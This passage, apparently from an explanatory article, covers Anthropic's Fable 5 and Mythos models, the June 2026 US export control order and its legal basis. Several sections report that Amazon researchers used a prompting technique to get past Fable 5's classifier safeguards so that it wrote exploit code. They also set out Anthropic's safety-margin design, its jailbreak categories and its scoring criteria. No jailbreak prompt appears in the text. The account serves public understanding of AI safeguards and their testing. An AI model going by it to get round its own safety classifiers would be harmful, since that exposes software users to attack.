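Others defended the decision. The independent developer Simon Willison supported it in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). In *Claude Mythos*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI had acted on a general worry about what GPT-2 might do in 2019, while Anthropic had a specific worry about working attacks on software that everyone uses.

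Defenders also point to the financial cost to Anthropic, which kept its best model off general sale for two months, until it released Fable 5. The cost was real, but outsiders cannot tell how large it was. Few customers may have wanted to pay $125 per million tokens, and Anthropic may have lacked the computing capacity to serve them. The $100 million in credits also costs the company less than $100 million to provide, and the publicity offset some of the expense.

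Independent test results are better evidence than a rival's announcement, since every AI company gains from having a model that sounds formidable. AISI, which had no product to sell, found a clear advance in its tests. OpenAI's models later beat a much harder British cyber range, within the six to 12 months that Anthropic had predicted.

A fair test of the remaining dispute would give Mythos Preview and several public models the same unfamiliar code and the same budget, then have maintainers judge the reports without knowing which model wrote them. In Anthropic's closest attempt, each model ran once from each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source projects. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two mildest categories, compared with roughly 250 to 275 for each of two older Claude models. It also took full control of ten programs, while the older models took control of none. But Anthropic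 ran the test itself, compared only its own models, and counted crashes and takeovers instead of asking maintainers which flaws mattered. The hashes from April will also help if the documents behind them describe serious, working exploits.

Motive is harder to test, because a true warning can also advertise the product. The most useful evidence is what a company publishes when the facts are unflattering. Anthropic disclosed that the model's remote attacks on Linux had failed, that the FFmpeg video flaw in its announcement was not critical, and that the risk from new biological weapons would remain low if Mythos Preview were released to everyone. A company interested only in sounding dangerous would have left these out. However, Anthropic also publicised the model's severity ratings before maintainers had assessed most of the flaws, and the maintainers who have since assessed them gave much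 lower ratings.

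## The June 2026 export control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, two months after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. It gave the less restricted Mythos 5 to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Three days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models, and the controls lasted 18 days.

### From release to shutdown

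The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 and found a way to prompt it that bypassed its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic what its researchers had found.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traced how the finding reached the government. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and he did so the same day. Bessent was leading the government's response to Mythos because AI-driven cyberattacks threatened the financial system. Jassy also said that the cyber abilities of all frontier models worried him, including those from other companies.

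On Friday officials called Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was fairly simple and that people could get the same results from other public models, but this did not persuade the officials. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and by 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline.

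| Date | What happened | Which customers had access afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models | Fable 5: the public. Mythos 5: a few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Commerce imposed the controls | None |
| 26 June | Commerce approved Mythos 5 for a list of organisations | Fable 5: none. Mythos 5: the listed organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce withdrew the controls | No change that day |
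| 1 July | Anthropic restored Fable 5 | Fable 5: the public, worldwide. Mythos 5: approved US organisations, with others to follow |

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, as Mayer Brown noted. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or transferring it to any foreign person, anywhere in the world. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Both accounts can be true, since Lutnick may have named the users he feared without saying what was wrong with the safeguards.

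American customers lost access too, because Anthropic could not check nationality. Its other models stayed available to everyone.

Commerce issued the order without a formal interagency review. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler, the head of BIS, confirmed this to a House committee in July and said none was required. Export lawyers doubted that the department could control remote access to a model at all.

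### How Fable 5's safeguards worked

Anthropic used several layers of protection because it expected each one to fail sometimes. It trained Fable 5 to decline dangerous requests, looked for patterns of misuse afterwards, and kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. The layer at issue in June was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and replies during a conversation and block those that look harmful.

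A classifier can miss a dangerous request or block an innocent one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company chose to block many more innocent requests. Its classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as looking for flaws in a program. Anthropic also set them to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this extra band the safety margin. The margin was much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and many users complained.

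The width of the margin affects how much a jailbreak matters, because some jailbreaks only get an answer that Anthropic was blocking as a precaution. The company sorts jailbreaks by how far past the margin they reach:

- A **minor** jailbreak gets an answer from inside the safety margin, or sometimes an ambiguous one.
- A **narrow harmful** jailbreak gets the model to give one specific kind of dangerous help.
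- A **universal** jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous help with a single technique.

Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic still expected someone to find one eventually, and said at launch that probably no developer could make a model immune to jailbreaks.

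### The dispute over the bypass

Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, gave the administration's account on X on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, he wrote that the jailbreak broke through the guardrails separating the consumer model from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. If Mythos was a cyber weapon, as he held, a bypass that let people operate it had to be serious. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the advanced model's full cyber abilities.

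Anthropic classed the jailbreak as minor. On 12 June it said that the flaws in the demonstration it had seen were simple and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Over the next two weeks it ran comparison tests on the examples in Amazon's report:

- **Finding the flaws.** Many less capable models found the same ones, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot.
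- **Demonstrating the exploit.** Every model Anthropic tested produced the same demonstration as Fable 5. These were Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7.

Haiku is Anthropic's small, cheap model, so if it could write the demonstration, the demonstration is poor evidence that anyone had accessed the abilities that made Mythos alarming. But the tests covered only what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5, not everything the same technique might have produced with more effort. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it ran the tests itself, and neither Amazon nor the government has published the report.

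Two outsiders supported Anthropic in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute and said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, had seen a copy of the findings and said they showed prompts designed for defensive work and no mass exploitation. Other people familiar with Amazon's concerns said Amazon worried that Fable 5 would write "proofs of concept", the short demonstrations that security teams use to understand a flaw before they fix it.

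This does not completely refute Sacks. A proof of concept is also the first part of an attack, and Anthropic had built classifiers to keep Fable 5 away from such work. Officials could fairly ask why the company was blocking work it thought was safe. Anthropic's answer is that it blocked the work as a safety margin, which makes sense as engineering but is hard to explain to a Treasury secretary by phone. The published evidence supports Anthropic's assessment of how dangerous this bypass was. The claim that the bypass unlocked Mythos's full abilities rests on officials whom FOX Business did not name.

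### Scoring the bypass

Part of the trouble was that nobody had an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak is. On 30 June Anthropic proposed scoring each one on four criteria, and said it was drafting a common framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Anthropic was a party to the dispute and wrote the criteria after it, so they are not a neutral test. They are still useful for sorting the published facts about Amazon's bypass:

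| Criterion | What earns a high score | Published facts | Likely score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Greatly speeds up even an expert, compared with existing tools | Weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same demonstration | Low |
| Breadth | One technique works for many kinds of attack | The report covered several flaws and one exploit; officials claimed much more | Low on Anthropic's account, high on the officials' |
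| Ease of weaponisation | Works within a try or two, with little skill | Anthropic called the technique simple, but the flaws it found were minor | Uncertain |
| Discoverability | The technique is widely known or already online | Amazon reported it privately; five other companies reportedly found a workaround too | Medium |

Anthropic's defence works against it on at least one score. The company told officials that the jailbreak was simple, which suggested that an attacker would need little skill and so raises the third score. The report of five other companies, if true, raises the fourth.

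Anthropic's case therefore rests on capability gain. There is a good argument for giving that criterion the most weight, because a government that takes away one model gains little if an attacker can get the same help from another. But the criterion compares a jailbreak with what is already available, and that baseline keeps rising. An exploit that would have scored high in 2025 scores low once several companies sell models that can write it, even though it does as much damage as before. Similarly, stronger open-weight models would have loosened the Diffusion Rule's control on closed ones.

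The June proposal also gave no weights for combining the scores. An official might care most about how easily others could repeat the technique, and an engineer about how much it added to existing tools, so the two could use the same table and still disagree about Fable 5.

### Whether Anthropic refused to act

The government also complained about Anthropic's behaviour. Sacks wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that the administration imposed the controls "reluctantly" after he refused. Sacks also accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. FOX Business quoted an unnamed senior official who blamed Anthropic's "recklessness". Another told Politico that officials had spent hours pleading with the company to cooperate and imposed the controls only as "a last resort".

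A source close to Anthropic told FOX Business that the company had never refused to fix anything. The source said the first call included no technical details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The two sides also disagreed about whether Amodei was reachable. The official said the company had claimed he was at a wellness retreat, while the source denied there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

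The accounts of the refusal differ less than they seem to. Anthropic did not take the model down when officials first asked, and it told them they were wrong about the danger, which an official could honestly call a refusal. But the eventual repair took about two weeks, so Anthropic could not have finished it within a 90-minute deadline. In practice, the officials were asking Anthropic to withdraw the model, and it declined until it received a legal order.

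Anthropic also had some reason to be surprised. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved the launch. But several sources told FOX Business that officials had warned Anthropic that the release would be the first test of the AI executive order Trump had signed on 2 June.

The jailbreak of Fable 5's classifiers does not explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, which had far fewer safeguards to bypass and was available only to vetted partners. Officials already had other concerns about Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, many of them overseas, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China.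 Other reports identified the company as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. Anthropic says it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

The news site Semafor also reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. In Axios's *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own security. Sacks gave a different condition the next day, saying the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak.

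Sacks denied that the administration's earlier quarrels with Anthropic had anything to do with the order. Those quarrels, especially the one with the Pentagon, had left little trust on either side. When Anthropic brought in an outside specialist to assess Amazon's findings, officials dismissed the specialist as a "radical Democrat".

### What ended the order

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. The talks had stalled by Tuesday, according to Herrera and Nolan, and officials were reportedly insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass. Many AI security specialists say no developer knows how to build these. By Thursday, Politico was reporting work on a deal that included a shared method for judging future jailbreaks, which suggests that the government had become willing to accept guardrails that could sometimes be bypassed.

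Commerce first relaxed the order on 26 June, when it allowed companies and government agencies on an approved list to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners to use the model, and cited "significant progress" in the talks, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). Mythos 5 therefore returned before Fable 5, the public model, even though it was less protected. This was consistent with the worry about diversion, because Commerce could check a list of organisations but not the millions of people who might use Fable 5.

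For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier against the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and Anthropic says the remaining cases may yield information too limited to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted in mid-June that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

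The 99 per cent figure applies to one technique and is weak evidence of how the safeguards would handle the next one. Anthropic also says the technique had exposed nothing dangerous. Researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic, the only public source for CAISI's opinion, reports that they found both "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did think so of the original version, its view is awkward for the Commerce Department, which had ordered the shutdown.

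Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. FOX Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as basing the decision on BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the two models. Fortune (2026) reports that he also spoke of ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. According to Reuters in techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, he wrote in his letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity.

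Anthropic published a longer set of commitments the same day:

- **Access before release.** When a model materially advances abilities relevant to national security, designated government partners will get early access to the model and its safeguards. Anthropic's engineers will work alongside them during testing.
- **Information about jailbreaks and misuse.** Anthropic will investigate significant cases quickly, notify the government, and share its new safeguards for independent testing. It will send officials its threat intelligence reports before publication and join the government's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.
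- **Joint research.** The company will set up teams for shared government priorities, provide computing power for government tests and research, and lend its expertise in attacking and evaluating models.
- **A common standard.** Anthropic will work with the government and its competitors towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard, and contribute tests and tools.

It also opened a programme for researchers to report jailbreaks and promised a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

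Anthropic had already shared models with government testers for nearly two years, so much of this extended existing work. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments". Those commitments are voluntary on paper, but breaking them could now lead to a shutdown of Fable 5.

Anthropic had never objected to such a power in principle. In its statement on the night of 12 June, it said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". It again asked for formal regulation on 30 June, but the agreement that brought Fable 5 back was a letter to one company, not a regulation.

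### Effects abroad

SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that the order made no exception for nationals of allied countries. British government testers had helped probe Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but British users lost access to the model along with everyone else.

The practical loss to customers was shorter-lived than the political one. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few businesses can have depended on it, and customers could return to older Claude models. But the order showed foreign buyers that an American official could remove a commercial service worldwide on a Friday evening without identifying anything they had done wrong. DW described allies as stunned by a US "kill switch". Key (2026) asked in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* whether Britain was ready to be cut off from the latest technology.

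Governments could raise the issue in person a few days later, at the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains. Amodei sat beside the French president, Emmanuel Macron, at a meeting that Trump also attended, and urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI regulation. The next day, in Seoul, Anthropic's head of international business told reporters he was very confident that the models would return within days. They returned about a week later than he predicted.

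Foreign organisations in Project Glasswing had more at stake because they were using Mythos models to find flaws in their own systems. The 26 June approval restored access to Mythos 5 only for a set of US organisations. After the controls ended on 30 June, no partner needed a licence, but Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on widening access to the rest, in the US and abroad, so the government still had a say in which foreign defenders could use the model.

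The letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), allowed Anthropic's foreign staff and the foreign employees of listed organisations to use Mythos 5, but did not mention Fable 5. On that wording, a Canadian engineer at Anthropic could work with Mythos 5, the less protected model, for four days before the law allowed them to use Fable 5, the public one. The order may also have kept some of Anthropic's own specialists from working on the repair that Commerce wanted.

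### The claim that lawmakers used Anthropic's warnings

Some accounts say that lawmakers cited Anthropic's own risk disclosures when they urged an export ban, but the claim appears to have no primary source. It probably came from a Financial Times analysis that Ars Technica published ten days after the order as *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). The analysis attributes the charge to critics and technologists, including LeCun, who wrote that Amodei's "ridiculous fear-mongering" had paid off.

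By the newspaper's count, about five in every 1,000 words from Anthropic or Amodei in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. "Vulnerability" appeared 128 times in Anthropic's output and ten times in OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic reports thousands of software flaws through Project Glasswing. Ars Technica also notes that Anthropic's use of such language had roughly halved since 2023. The count confirms that Anthropic warns more than OpenAI does, but not that anyone in government acted because of the warnings.

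Members of Congress who spoke about the order that week mostly questioned it, and the news site CyberScoop described their responses as sceptical and cautious. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick to disclose the legal authority, technical evaluations and review process behind the order, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from Sam Liccardo's office.

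Anthropic's warnings did shape the episode, but less directly. Bessent was following Mythos because of what the company had said it could do, and officials who had heard for two months that it was too dangerous to release were unlikely to ignore news of a flaw in its safeguards. Sacks came closest to the argument the story attributes to lawmakers. He wrote that Anthropic had itself lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, which goes beyond anything in the company's April announcement. But Sacks is a presidential adviser, and he was defending an order Lutnick had signed the day before.

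## Whether access to a hosted model is an export

The Commerce Department withdrew its controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after 18 days, before any court had decided whether it had the power to impose them. The doubt is whether using a hosted model involves an "export". Commerce can require a licence when someone exports an item, sends it on from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. Most of the customers who lost access in June had never received an item, because they had typed questions to a model that stayed on Anthropic's servers. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that Commerce had expanded laws about transfers of sensitive technology to cover "the mere usage" of a model.

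### The two grounds in the letter

Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The Harvard Law Review notes that "foreign person" includes companies and other bodies incorporated outside the United States, as well as individuals. Lutnick cited two legal grounds.

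Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Congress wrote it for technologies that the control lists do not yet cover. Federal agencies are supposed to identify these technologies together, after public notice and comment. They must consider whether other countries are developing the same technology and whether a control would stop it from spreading. Commerce may then act quickly, including by informing a single company that it needs a licence. Commerce must at least control exports to embargoed countries, but the statute sets no upper limit, so a control could apply worldwide.

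The weak point is the identification step. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The four House members who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June asked whether the department had followed the interagency and notice process before treating the models as an emerging technology and, if not, what allowed it to skip the process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the letter needed no interagency review. His statement does not answer the members' question, because section 4817 covers how the government identifies a technology, which comes before any letter.

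The other ground was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Under it, BIS can require a licence for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user, such as the intelligence branch of an army, in China, Russia, Venezuela or another listed country. The section applies to any item subject to the EAR, so the models did not have to be on the control list.

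This rule is much harder to apply worldwide. Earlier "is informed" letters about chips covered particular Chinese customers, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of the June order unprecedented. To cover an accountant in Toronto, Commerce has to rely on the risk of diversion. For example, Chinese military intelligence could open an account in Canada under a false name, which is a real possibility with a service that requires little more than a password and a payment card. But an intelligence officer could borrow an American's account just as easily, and the same reasoning would justify a worldwide licence requirement for almost any powerful online service.

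Both provisions set out when Commerce may require a licence for an export, but neither states that using a model over the internet is an export.

### An engineer in San Francisco and a customer in Toronto

Suppose a Canadian engineer on a work visa handles the weights of Fable 5 for Anthropic in San Francisco. Another Canadian, in Toronto, has a subscription and types questions into a chat window.

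When the engineer opens the weights, a deemed export to Canada probably takes place under any interpretation of the rules. According to the Harvard Law Review, direct access to weights is probably a release of technology, and BIS had classed weights as technology in the AI Diffusion Rule. But a deemed export does not always need a licence. Before 12 June the engineer could do this work without one, and Lutnick's letter changed that.

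The customer, by contrast, never receives the weights or the source code. The question goes to one of Anthropic's data centres, where computers run it through the weights and send back text. On the traditional reading, which BIS had followed for years, the model has not moved, so Anthropic has not exported it. On the government's reading in June, Anthropic exports the model to Canada by letting the customer use it. Lutnick used the same language when he relaxed the order two weeks later, writing that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" Mythos 5 to approved organisations, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Those organisations would still be using it on Anthropic's terms, so he was evidently treating access as an export.

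If the model gives the Toronto customer an unpublished method for making a controlled radar component, that answer may itself be an export of technology, even though the model stays where it is.

| What happens | Traditional reading | Government's reading in June |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer in San Francisco opens the weights | Deemed export to Canada, normally without a licence | Deemed export; licence needed |
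| The engineer asks the model a question through a chat window | No export of the model | Deemed export; licence needed |
| The customer in Toronto asks for help with a spreadsheet | No export | Export of the model; licence needed |
| The customer in Toronto receives controlled technical information | Export of the information; licence depends on the subject and the destination | Export of the model; licence needed whatever the answer contains |

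### Why remote use has not counted as an export

The traditional reading comes largely from advisory opinions that BIS issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014. In them, BIS took the view that a person who uses software in the cloud does not receive an export, provided the supplier transfers no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that they were still on BIS's website in June 2026. BIS can reverse an advisory opinion more easily than a regulation, but Lutnick's letter was an odd way to do it because it was confidential and addressed to one company.

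A 2016 BIS rule also supports this view. In it, BIS explained that a release has to reveal the technology, so "potential access" is not enough, and a brief look at an item may not be enough either. Fable 5's replies reveal little to a chat user about how the model works.

Commerce could answer that users can learn a great deal about a model if they ask it enough questions. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one, and Anthropic has often warned that Chinese laboratories do this to its models. The Harvard Law Review compares this with reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can laboriously reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet sharing object code is not a release under the deemed export rule. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make chatting with a model a release. The comparison is persuasive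 for ordinary customers and less so for someone who sends millions of questions to copy the model, but a narrower order could have dealt with that person.

Congress has also acted as if ECRA did not already grant this power. In January 2026 the House passed a bill that would add remote access to the activities ECRA controls. The vote was 369 to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. Rozenshtein explains that the House thought the bill necessary because export controls had not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software online. The Senate referred the bill to its banking committee. PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* still listed it there in August, and it appears to have gone no further.

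A summary by the bill-tracking site BillTrack50 describes remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, when that use poses a serious risk to national security. Under that definition, Commerce would need to show that the Toronto customer's access posed such a risk. The new power would therefore still be a weak basis for an order against every foreigner.

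A bill that only one chamber has passed is limited evidence of what existing law means. Legislators sometimes write a power into a statute to settle a dispute over whether it already exists, and this bill was mainly a response to Chinese companies renting American chips. Still, lawmakers kept describing remote access as a gap after Lutnick had supposedly filled it. On 26 June, while the order was in force, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies report suspected misuse of their chips to Commerce. According to IANS' *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026), they said existing controls restricted sales of advanced chips but did not adequately cover cloud access.

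The government was also cautious in its public rule on remote computing in November. The Bureau of Industry and Security released the rule but says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. They required a licence for chips, which are physically shipped. If they were confident that remote use is itself an export, they could have required a licence for that use directly.

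### The argument from outputs

The government's better argument is that what a model writes can itself be controlled technology. The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. The control list already covers some technology for developing "intrusion software", with an exception for people who disclose flaws so that others can fix them. A working exploit written by a chatbot might be controlled or fall under the exception, depending on who asked for it and why.

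The advisory opinions on cloud software may not help a developer of a hosted model, because BIS assumed in them that the supplier transferred no technology. That assumption is fair for an online payroll program but less safe for a model that can write a new technical explanation on request. In the Law Reform Institute's tests, leading American models produced information that is probably controlled.

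If a model's answer is an export, Just Security argues, the exporter is the company that built the model and gave the user access. The foreign user receives the information and so cannot be the exporter, while the company decides who gets access and what to block. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the company can be liable without intending anything wrong. It would not automatically be relieved of responsibility if a user tricked the model with a jailbreak.

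On this view, AI companies may have been breaking export law for some time, so the argument applies to far more than two Anthropic models. But it supports a much narrower order than the one in June. Commerce could tell a developer to block certain answers or to keep certain users away from certain subjects. Rozenshtein reasons that a ban on all foreign access would need a preventive justification, that Anthropic's filters were too weak to block dangerous answers. The dispute over Amazon's jailbreak therefore matters legally, because if the bypass produced only what other public models already offered, a ban on every answer from Fable 5 is hard to defend as a precaution.

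Lutnick did not use the argument in his letter. He put the licence requirement on the models themselves and, as Mayer Brown observes, did not identify any controlled items that the models were necessary for making or using. Commerce also could not easily treat every future answer as already exported, because the 2016 rule excludes potential access.

### A developer's warnings as evidence

Mayer Brown doubts the order's worldwide reach, but it writes that the government's finding of a military-intelligence risk "has a factual basis in public record", given the models' reported offensive abilities.

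Anthropic wrote much of that record, including its April announcement of Mythos Preview and its warning that such abilities could help US adversaries. The company had also described Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as the same underlying model, so an official who believed the safeguards had failed could apply its warnings about the restricted model to the public one.

The UK AI Security Institute and Mozilla had also contributed evidence, but only about the older model, Mythos Preview. The remaining evidence was press coverage of Amazon's jailbreak, which Anthropic disputed.

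Kessler told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and that BIS had relied on the government's own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global reports. He pointed to CAISI, Commerce's testing body, which had access to the models, so his claim is plausible. But CAISI's assessment is not public, and the published case for a military-intelligence risk still depends heavily on Anthropic's account.

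Publishing an evaluation can give Commerce evidence for a finding of "unacceptable risk", and the developer would struggle to dispute evidence it wrote itself. Publication could also matter in a prosecution, because criminal penalties under ECRA apply to wilful violations. A company that has published a test showing that its model gives out controlled information cannot easily plead ignorance later. This matters less for civil penalties, because civil liability is strict.

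The exposure seems real but modest. OpenAI published its highest danger rating for GPT-6 Astra in September, and Commerce issued no comparable public order. The immediate trigger in June was a finding that Amazon reported privately. Keeping quiet would also have been risky for Anthropic, which used its own comparison tests to argue that the jailbreak was minor. Government testers can also discover a model's abilities whether or not the developer writes about them.

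The lack of a common standard makes disclosure unfair to the company that discloses. The House members asked Lutnick whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities and whether Commerce had tested them all the same way. If Commerce had not, the company that published the most would be the easiest to act against. A developer's lawyers might then advise it to test less or to describe the results more vaguely.

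### Testers who need a licence

Export law can also hinder model testing before anyone publishes the results. To learn whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, specialists try to get dangerous instructions out of it and record what it produces. Many of those specialists are foreign. In *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) argue that the law may treat an ordinary exchange between colleagues as an export. For example, an American tester in Washington who sends results containing controlled information to a British colleague in California makes a deemed export to Britain.

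The difficulty depends on which rules apply:

- **Dual-use information under the EAR**, such as a proprietary method for producing the toxin ricin. Testers often need no licence to share it with citizens of the Australia Group, whose 43 members cooperate against chemical and biological weapons. For a specialist from elsewhere, they will usually have to apply to BIS.
- **Military information under ITAR**, such as how to weaponise anthrax. Testers need State Department permission to share it with virtually any foreigner. Britain, Canada and Australia have some exemptions from ITAR, but these exclude controlled information about biological agents.

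Getting permission can take a month or more, while AI companies try to finish their tests in weeks. A company can delay the release, leave foreign experts out, or take the legal risk. Agencies can grant authorisations that last several years, which would help a stable team more than one that hires a new expert for each model.

An additional rule forbids American testers from providing services they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons anywhere in the world. Bloomfield and colleagues think the rule should not apply to honest safety testing, but BIS has not confirmed this.

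The exemption for published information perversely favours publishing test results over sharing them in confidence. Confidential results do not qualify for it, but under the EAR the same results would generally fall outside the controls once a company posted them on an open website. A tester may therefore need a licence to discuss a dangerous answer privately with a trusted colleague who ought to see it.

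In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for general permission to test models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without individual licences. Bloomfield and colleagues propose guidance on how to get permission quickly, and a safe harbour for approved organisations that screen their staff, keep records for inspection, and share results only with people from low-risk countries. This would remove most of the difficulty with little loss of security. They also see some value in the present law, since a company that may be liable for the information foreigners get from its model has a reason to find out what information the model provides.

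The June order created the same problem on a larger scale. The UK AI Security Institute lost access to the two models while evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The order was meant to contain a dangerous model, but it also stopped an evaluation by one of the few outside bodies able to measure the danger.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

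Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers did. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, filed suit in Washington against the government (No. 1:26-cv-02225). Legion is American, but some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. It built its platform on Anthropic's models and described the harm from the order as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek an injunction while the case went on.

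According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion based its complaint on its contractual right to use Fable 5. It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under both ECRA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most American sanctions.

The Treasury has already used the sanctions law to stop companies from supplying some cloud services to Russia, and the law covers online services more clearly than export control does. But Congress has barred the government from using it to restrict "informational materials", and Legion argued that this limit protects Fable 5 and its answers. The Harvard Law Review considers it arguable that they are informational materials. It also notes that the limit does not apply to the export regulations, so Legion's argument may not help against a letter that cited only ECRA and the EAR.

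Another obstacle for Legion was that ECRA exempts export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies. So Legion would probably have to show that Commerce had acted wholly outside its powers or had violated the Constitution. The argument that remote access is not an export fits the first ground, since Commerce has no licensing power over something that is not an export.

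A week after Legion sued, Lutnick withdrew the controls. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) warned that the terms of the settlement still needed scrutiny. No court appears to have ruled in the case. The government can argue that the case is moot because Legion has its model back and a court could give it little more. Legion's best reply is that Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement, and courts are wary of dismissing a case when the defendant has voluntarily stopped the challenged conduct but could resume it.

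### Free speech and licences for weights

A licence requirement can also raise a First Amendment problem, since the government normally may not make people ask permission before they speak. AI models complicate this because their weights are very different from their answers.

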